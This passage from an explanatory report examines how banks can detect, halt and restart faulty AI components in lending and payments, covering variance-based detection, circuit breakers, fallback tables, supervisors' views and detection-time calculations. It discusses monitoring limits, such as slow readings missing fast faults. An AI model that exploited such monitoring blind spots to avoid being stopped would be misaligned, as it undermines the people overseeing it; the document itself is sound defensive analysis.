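Here E[R | x] is the average risk for given values of the indicators. The first term on the right is the variation that the indicators explain, and the second is the variation that remains. The two estimates agree completely only if the second term is zero, which requires the indicators to capture everything that affects the risk.

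Nagaraj and Lee simulate a risk that depends on three indicators and random noise. The indicators contribute 1.74 units of variance and the noise 0.09, so the indicators explain 1.74/1.83, or 95%, of the total. When they add a hidden influence with a variance of 1.44, the indicators explain only 1.74/3.27, or 53%. In this artificial case, the unexplained variance is a close measure of the hidden influence.

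At the porter's bank, engineers working from a map of software links might estimate that the new document model could cause at most five wrong refusals a month, through errors in the income figure. A formula fitted to past decision reversals might predict 30, because these had risen with the number of letters. If the gap of 25 persisted for months, that would be a good reason to look for a path missing from the map. Nagaraj and Lee rightly warn against simply adjusting one estimate to match the other.

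The method depends on the two estimates missing different problems. If the bank never reopens refusals of people with irregular pay, its incident records won't show the problem. Both estimates could then be close to five, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Large banks might have enough reversed loan decisions to fit a useful formula, but hardly any have enough severe AI incidents.

A gap also doesn't show what caused it. Agents might be failing together because they share a hidden weakness, because one fault is spreading, or because they copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that totals alone cannot distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, a bank would have to change something deliberately, for example by preventing half the agents from reading the others' messages, and compare the results. Adding more indicators to the formula is a poor substitute, because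 even an irrelevant one improves the fit to past data.

### Stopping one part without breaking others

After detecting a fault, a bank still has to stop it. A circuit breaker needs a measure to track, a limit that triggers it, something to halt and a plan for the halted work. The porter's bank could stop the agent from sending more letters if more than 20 applicants in a week were due to get a third letter. If the limit were too low, the breaker would stop harmless work too often, and staff might start to override it. The breaker could also act in stages, first sending cases to a clerk and halting the agent only if the number of these applicants kept rising.

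Someone also needs the authority to act. The operations team can halt its agent and the data-science team can withdraw its document model, but neither has an obvious reason to do so to protect the fraud score. The bank could give a duty officer written authority to stop any component in the lending process, including at night. If a supplier runs the model, the bank may only be able to cut the connection. Old login arrangements can also make it hard to stop one component alone. If an agent shares credentials with an overnight job, cancelling them stops both.

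Stopping a component can do more damage than the original fault:

| Component stopped | What could go wrong | A possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Document model | The middleware sends an income of zero, and the affordability rule refuses everyone | Clerks enter incomes by hand |
| Fraud model | Other software treats a missing score as zero, and forged applications pass | The bank holds applications until it has a score |
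| Agent | Incomplete applications wait indefinitely | Staff send one standard letter |
| Pricing model | Approved applicants get no offer | The bank uses a fixed table of rates |
| Affordability rule | The rule is in the core's code, so engineers cannot stop it separately | The bank stops accepting new applications |

Falling back to manual entry requires enough clerks to do the work. With 1,000 applications a month, they would have to enter about 48 incomes each working day. At 15 minutes each, that is 12 hours of work, or roughly two full-time clerks. The bank may no longer employ them if it bought the document model to save their wages.

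Restarting can also cause problems. After a three-day halt, about 140 applications would reach the fraud model at once, and it might flag the surge as an attack. If the agent had lost its record of past letters, it would send them again, and each reply would add ten points to a fraud score. It is safer to restart upstream components first, check their outputs and release the backlog slowly. A bank is unlikely to find all of these problems by reviewing its plans, but it can find most of them by rehearsing a shutdown on a quiet day.

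Euro-area supervisors appear to want this kind of preparation. Khaleej Times reports that they requested AI maps to allow controlled shutdown and restart. The published letters of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, are less specific. In June the ECB (2026) told a member of the European Parliament that it had collected information on banks' AI strategies and uses, and that AI risks were a supervisory priority for 2026–28. In July the ECB (2026) asked banks for action plans, due by 31 October, to deal with cyberattacks that use AI. The plans were to include replacing outdated technology and improving response and recovery, but they might not cover a bank's own agents.

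### Breakers and backups beyond one bank

Some faults would need a market-wide response. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) asked whether authorities need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a matter for research. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations of AI agents to find out which design features could lead to herding.

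A market-wide halt stops all firms together, which avoids a problem with individual breakers. During the flash crash of May 2010, firms that withdrew to protect themselves made the fall worse. But a general halt also stops firms whose models work well and people who urgently need to sell. Falling prices or a surge in orders trigger it, so it does nothing about slow faults in lending. Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes, which makes automatic limits more important.

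Her questions about recovery are more relevant to old core systems. She asked whether key firms should have completely separate systems to take over in an emergency, or be able to rebuild a compromised core quickly from "bare metal" (computers with nothing installed). She also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, citing Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme. According to Khaleej Times, British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine independent recovery systems, which are expensive. The supervisors plan to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements.

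An independent backup would help if an attack or a bad update disabled the core banking system. It would not help much with a bad interaction between models if the bank had copied the same models, rules and connections to it, because the same interaction would happen there. A simpler backup that only held balances and made basic payments might do better because it would leave out most of the interactions, though it could not process loans.

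Slow faults make recovery harder because the most recent backup already contains the errors. If a fault has been altering records for five weeks, the bank needs a backup from before it began, and then has to add back five weeks of genuine transactions without repeating the errors. A log of which component version made each change would help staff separate the genuine transactions from the errors.

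### Faults that last minutes and faults that last weeks

A monitor can limit harm only if the time to detect a fault plus the time to react is shorter than the time the fault takes to do serious damage. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the average time to detection as

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/I)

Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and I is how much information each reading gives about the fault. In the paper's example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards a limit that it would reach in 20 seconds. With readings every 0.1 seconds, α of 0.001 and I of 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds. Reacting takes another 0.05 seconds, so the control acts before borrowing has covered a fifth of the distance to the limit.

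Making α ten times smaller would increase the detection time only to about 4.7 seconds. Taking a reading every 30 seconds would increase it to over 17 minutes, which is far too late, even if each reading were perfectly accurate. A bank that calculates its risk figures overnight therefore can't use them to control a fast agent. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes the bank knows roughly what kind of change to look for.

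Two invented faults show how much the monitoring task can vary. One duplicates instant payments worth £5,000 a minute. The other, from the porter example, causes about seven wrong refusals a week. Times are measured from the first harm.

| Fault | How the bank finds and stops it | Time to stop | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | Automatic breaker after three one-minute readings | 3 minutes | £15,000 |
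| Duplicate payments | The same alarm, but a person takes nine minutes to respond | 12 minutes | £60,000 |
| Duplicate payments | Check of the accounts the next morning | 15 hours | £4.5 million |
| Wrong refusals | Weekly count for applicants with irregular pay, then a week to act | 2 weeks | About 14 people |
| Wrong refusals | Two months of total approvals, then a week to act | Over 2 months | About 67 people |
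| Wrong refusals | Annual validation | 1 year | About 360 people |

For the payments, automatic action saves £45,000 compared with waiting for a person. For the refusals, it would gain at most a week, which would spare about seven people a wrong refusal, while choosing a better measure would spare more than 50. An even better measure would be the number of applicants due a third letter. If each round of papers takes a week, that number would jump about a week before the first wrong refusal. Some people would still be partway through the process when the bank acted, so staff would also have to correct the upload counts in their files.

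Monitoring can limit the number of wrong refusals, and staff can repair many of those that occur. It does less to prevent irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee model irreversible disasters as events that arrive without warning at a constant rate Λ, so the chance of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT) regardless of monitoring. At a rate of one every 50 years, the chance over five years is about 10%. Lowering that chance requires removing the agent's power to act, or building in a delay longer than the total time needed to detect a fault and react to it.

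That result is about whether any disaster happens, and it assumes that runtime controls, even halting the agent, do not change the rate. Many faults in banks repeat, so stopping them early can limit the total loss. In the payments example, the breaker cannot recover the first £15,000, but it prevents almost all of the £4.5 million that would otherwise follow. So monitoring is worthwhile even for irreversible actions if each one is small and the bank can survive the first few. If a single transfer is large enough to threaten the bank, an alarm afterwards comes too late to prevent the loss.

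Monitoring may miss some harm altogether. An applicant who gives up after the second letter has neither been refused nor received a loan, and many systems would mark the application as withdrawn. Unless the bank counts withdrawals and compares them with the letters it sent, the applicant will appear to have changed their mind.
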